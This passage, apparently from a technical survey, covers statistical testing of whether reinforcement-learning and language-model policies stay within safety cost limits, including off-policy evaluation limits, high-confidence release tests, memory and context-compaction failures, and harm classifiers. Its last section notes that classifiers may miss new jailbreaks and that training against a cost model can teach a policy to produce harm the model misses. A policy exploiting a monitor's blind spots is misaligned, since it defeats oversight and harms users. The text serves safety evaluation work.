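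GS and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of a navigation policy that had been trained with a multiplier and an average cost limit of 25. The measured average was 29.3, but the Hoeffding upper bound on the true average was 44.3 because the calculation allowed for costs of up to 1,000 per episode. The policy still passed their acceptance test, which allowed at most 5% of episodes to fail the task or exceed a cost budget of 100, because the upper bound on that failure rate was 3.3%. In a related test with slight disturbances, lowering the budget from 100 to 25 raised the average upper bound from 3.3% to 47.5%, so a pass is hard to interpret unless the budget is reported with it.

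Student's t-test usually gives a much smaller margin than Hoeffding's inequality because it uses the measured variance, but the test is unreliable when costs are rare and large. Suppose one episode in 1,000 costs 10 and the rest cost nothing, so the expected cost is 0.01. A sample of 500 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no costly episode. The measured variance is then zero, and the test gives an upper bound of zero on the expected cost.

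### Why logged episodes are a poor substitute

Running an untested policy can be dangerous, so an operator may prefer to use episodes recorded under another policy, π_0. Off-policy evaluation multiplies each recorded cost return by a weight

w = Π π(a_t | h_t) / π_0(a_t | h_t)

where π is the new policy. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected cost, provided π_0 sometimes takes every action that π might take. The difficulty is that the ratios multiply along the history.

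Suppose π_0 picks each of two actions with probability 0.5 at every step, while π picks one of them with probability 0.9. Under π_0, the expected squared ratio of π's action probability to π_0's is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64 per step, so the expected squared importance weight after 20 steps is 1.64²⁰, or about 19,800. Suppose also that each episode ends with a cost of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Estimating π's expected cost with a standard error of 0.01 then takes 2,500 fresh episodes run with π, or about 99 million episodes recorded with π_0.

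Better estimators cannot remove this growth in general. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, combine the weights with predictions of future reward. They prove that when the state is the full history and the reward comes at the end, the variance per episode of any unbiased estimator is at least

Σ_t E[ w_{t−1}² Var(V(h_t)) ]

Here w_{t−1} is the product of the ratios before step t, and Var(V(h_t)) measures how much the next observation changes the expected result. The proof also applies to cost. Jiang and Li's estimator reaches this bound if its predictions are exact, but in the example it would still need about 50 million recorded episodes.

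*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) notes that long responses make the problem worse for language models. Even if the expected squared ratio is only 1.01 per token, the expected squared weight is about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. But *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that generating text is cheap and grading it is the main expense. An operator can usually generate fresh responses in a controlled setting, so there is little reason to rely on old ones.

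Weighting only by recent actions reduces the variance if the effects of earlier events soon fade. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability* (2021) proves that the estimate's error then shrinks with more data, though more slowly than usual, and that no method can improve on this rate in general.

Another approach is to fit a model of the hidden process to the log and run the new policy in the model. Zhang and Jiang (2025), in *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs*, prove that this can work with a manageable number of episodes if the log covers the relevant states and actions and either π_0 is memoryless or single observations reveal enough about the hidden state. By contrast, they show that no method can work in general if it queries the new policy only on recorded histories.

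Zhang and Jiang left open the case where π_0 has memory and only a sequence of observations reveals the state. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, shows that the number of recorded episodes needed in this case can grow exponentially with episode length. In the example, an agent moves along one of two identical-looking lanes. The recorded policy often passes through gates that reset the lane and erase the effect of an unknown first move. The new policy never uses a gate, so only recorded episodes without gates are informative, and their share shrinks by a third with each extra step. To estimate the new policy's value to within 1/8 with 90% reliability, the best possible estimator needs 43 recorded episodes of 4 steps, or 143,982 of 24 steps. If the new policy can be run directly, seven episodes are enough at either length.

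Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing After Overwriting*, construct a case where the required number of episodes quadruples with each additional step in an episode. They also show that this number no longer depends on episode length if some episodes log a sensor reading of the hidden state before a reset and others log a reading afterwards to calibrate the sensor.

### Tests that return no policy

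An algorithm can withhold a policy when the evidence is too weak. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes one that computes confidence bounds for several candidate policies, divides the permitted error among them, and returns "No Solution Found" if none qualifies.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this idea to language models. They set aside some prompts for a safety test and fine-tune on the rest with a multiplier, inflating the cost estimate so that the model is more likely to pass. They then use the held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost of the model's responses, and release the model only if the bound is within the limit. If the bound is valid with probability 1 − δ, the probability of releasing a model that breaks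 the limit is at most δ.

The test limits the probability that an unsafe model passes to δ, but the probability that a released model is unsafe can be higher. If 100 candidates all slightly exceed the limit, about five can pass at δ = 0.05, and all five are unsafe. Retraining a rejected model and testing it again on the same prompts breaks the guarantee. To keep it, the developer needs fresh prompts for each attempt and must divide δ among the attempts.

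In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the test, and evaluation on a larger dataset confirmed that each met the limit. With no failures in 30 trials, the failure rate is below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is consistent with the theorem. However, none of the candidates was unsafe, so the trials give little evidence that the test would reject an unsafe one.

If a candidate fails, the developer can keep the existing model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses such a rule, selecting a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement is positive. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (2023) covers existing policies with finite memory and reports reliable improvement even on problems where finite memory is not sufficient in general. These rules are not enough if the existing model already breaks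 the limit.

### Splitting results by type of history

A policy can meet the limit on average while violating it on every history of a rare type, as the corridor robot does after a warning. The operator should therefore report results separately for groups of histories, such as episodes with an early warning, sessions with shortened context, or conversations about a dangerous topic. Choosing the groups after seeing the results would invalidate the confidence level.

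Each additional group requires more data. For k groups with a combined error of 5%, each group needs about ln(20k)/p episodes without a violation to show that its violation rate is below p. The table gives the largest number of equal-sized groups that a sample can support.

| Total episodes | Each rate below 5% | Each rate below 1% | Each rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 24 groups | 6 groups | 1 group |
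| 15,000 | 100 groups | 24 groups | 3 groups |

Random sampling rarely produces groups of equal size. If a warning occurs in one episode out of 1,000, collecting the 300 warning episodes needed to bound that group's violation rate at 1% would require about 300,000 randomly sampled episodes. It is quicker to create warning episodes deliberately and weight each group's result by its frequency in use. The policy must process the whole history of each created episode so that its memory has the right content.

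### Failures that come from memory

| Failure | How it shows | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not reset the memory vector | An episode's cost depends on the previous episode | Repeat the same episodes in a different order with the same random numbers |
| The software cuts off or summarises old context | Violations rise after the cut, while task scores may stay the same | State a prohibition early and check compliance after several cuts |
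| Episodes are longer than in training | Cost per step rises beyond the training length | Run episodes as long as those in deployment and plot cost by step |
| The mix of users changes | The average changes even if each group's rate stays the same | Reweight the group results by current shares |

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) attributes failures on long sequences to memory vectors that the model never encountered in training. Starting some training sequences from vectors left by earlier ones largely fixed the problem. After 100 extra training steps, the models could handle sequences of 32,000 tokens. A vector left over from a previous episode could cause a similar failure, although the paper does not test this. Carrying vectors over would also make test episodes dependent on one another, which would invalidate the sample sizes above.

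Context loss may not appear in short tests. In one of Wang and colleagues' tool-use settings, summaries kept about 90% of user constraints when the context was 10,000 tokens long, but a smaller share as the context grew towards 100,000. Salle and colleagues found that GPT agents averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run when compaction began at 160,000 tokens, but at most two when it began at 380,000. A test should therefore use the same compaction threshold as the deployed system and run for as long. Even without compaction, agents can follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation grows, according to work cited in *Governance Decay* (2026).

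A policy can start to exceed its limit when its users change, even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the violation rate is 0.1% for ordinary users and 5% for people who try to misuse the system. If misusers account for 1% of sessions, the overall rate is 0.15%. If their share rises to 10%, the overall rate is 0.59%.

Physical conditions can change too. When GS and colleagues added sensor noise scaled to 5% of each reading's range, the share of episodes in which their navigation policy exceeded a cost of 100 rose from 2.1% to 11.2%. That policy had no memory, so it could not average out noise over several readings.

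### When a learned model measures the cost

If a classifier decides which responses count as harmful, the test bounds the rate of flagged responses. Let θ be the true rate of harm, s the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate is

sθ + f(1 − θ)

With θ = 0.1%, s = 90% and f = 1%, the classifier flags 1.09% of responses, and more than nine in ten of those are harmless. If s is close to zero for some kind of harm, such as answers to a new jailbreak, the policy may still produce that harm even when the classifier flags nothing.

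Another problem with the safety test of Chittepu and colleagues is that they train the cost model only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would leave all comparisons unchanged, so a threshold of 0 does not by itself separate safe from harmful responses. The theorem bounds the average score, but we need human labels to establish which scores correspond to safe responses.

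*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a correction that uses a random human-labelled sample. It subtracts the average difference between the classifier's labels and the human labels (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) from the overall flagged rate. The result is unbiased but can be imprecise for rare harms. In the example above, the correction with 1,000 human labels has a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, three times the true rate. Using the human labels alone gives a standard error of 0.10 points. The correction helps only when classifier errors are rarer than the harm.

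*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for the classifier's two error rates instead. In simulations with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. But at a harm rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 200 responses has an 82% chance of containing no harmful ones, so it usually provides no data on how often the classifier misses harm.

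To bound the rate of harm that the classifier misses, people must label a random sample of the responses it did not flag. If a sample of 3,000 contains no harm, the harm rate among unflagged responses is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This takes as many labels as a direct test without a classifier.

The labelled responses should come from the finished policy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a classifier's error rates can differ between models, so a correction based on one model's responses can be wrong for another's. Training against a cost model adds to this risk, because it can teach the policy to produce the harmful responses that the cost model misses.
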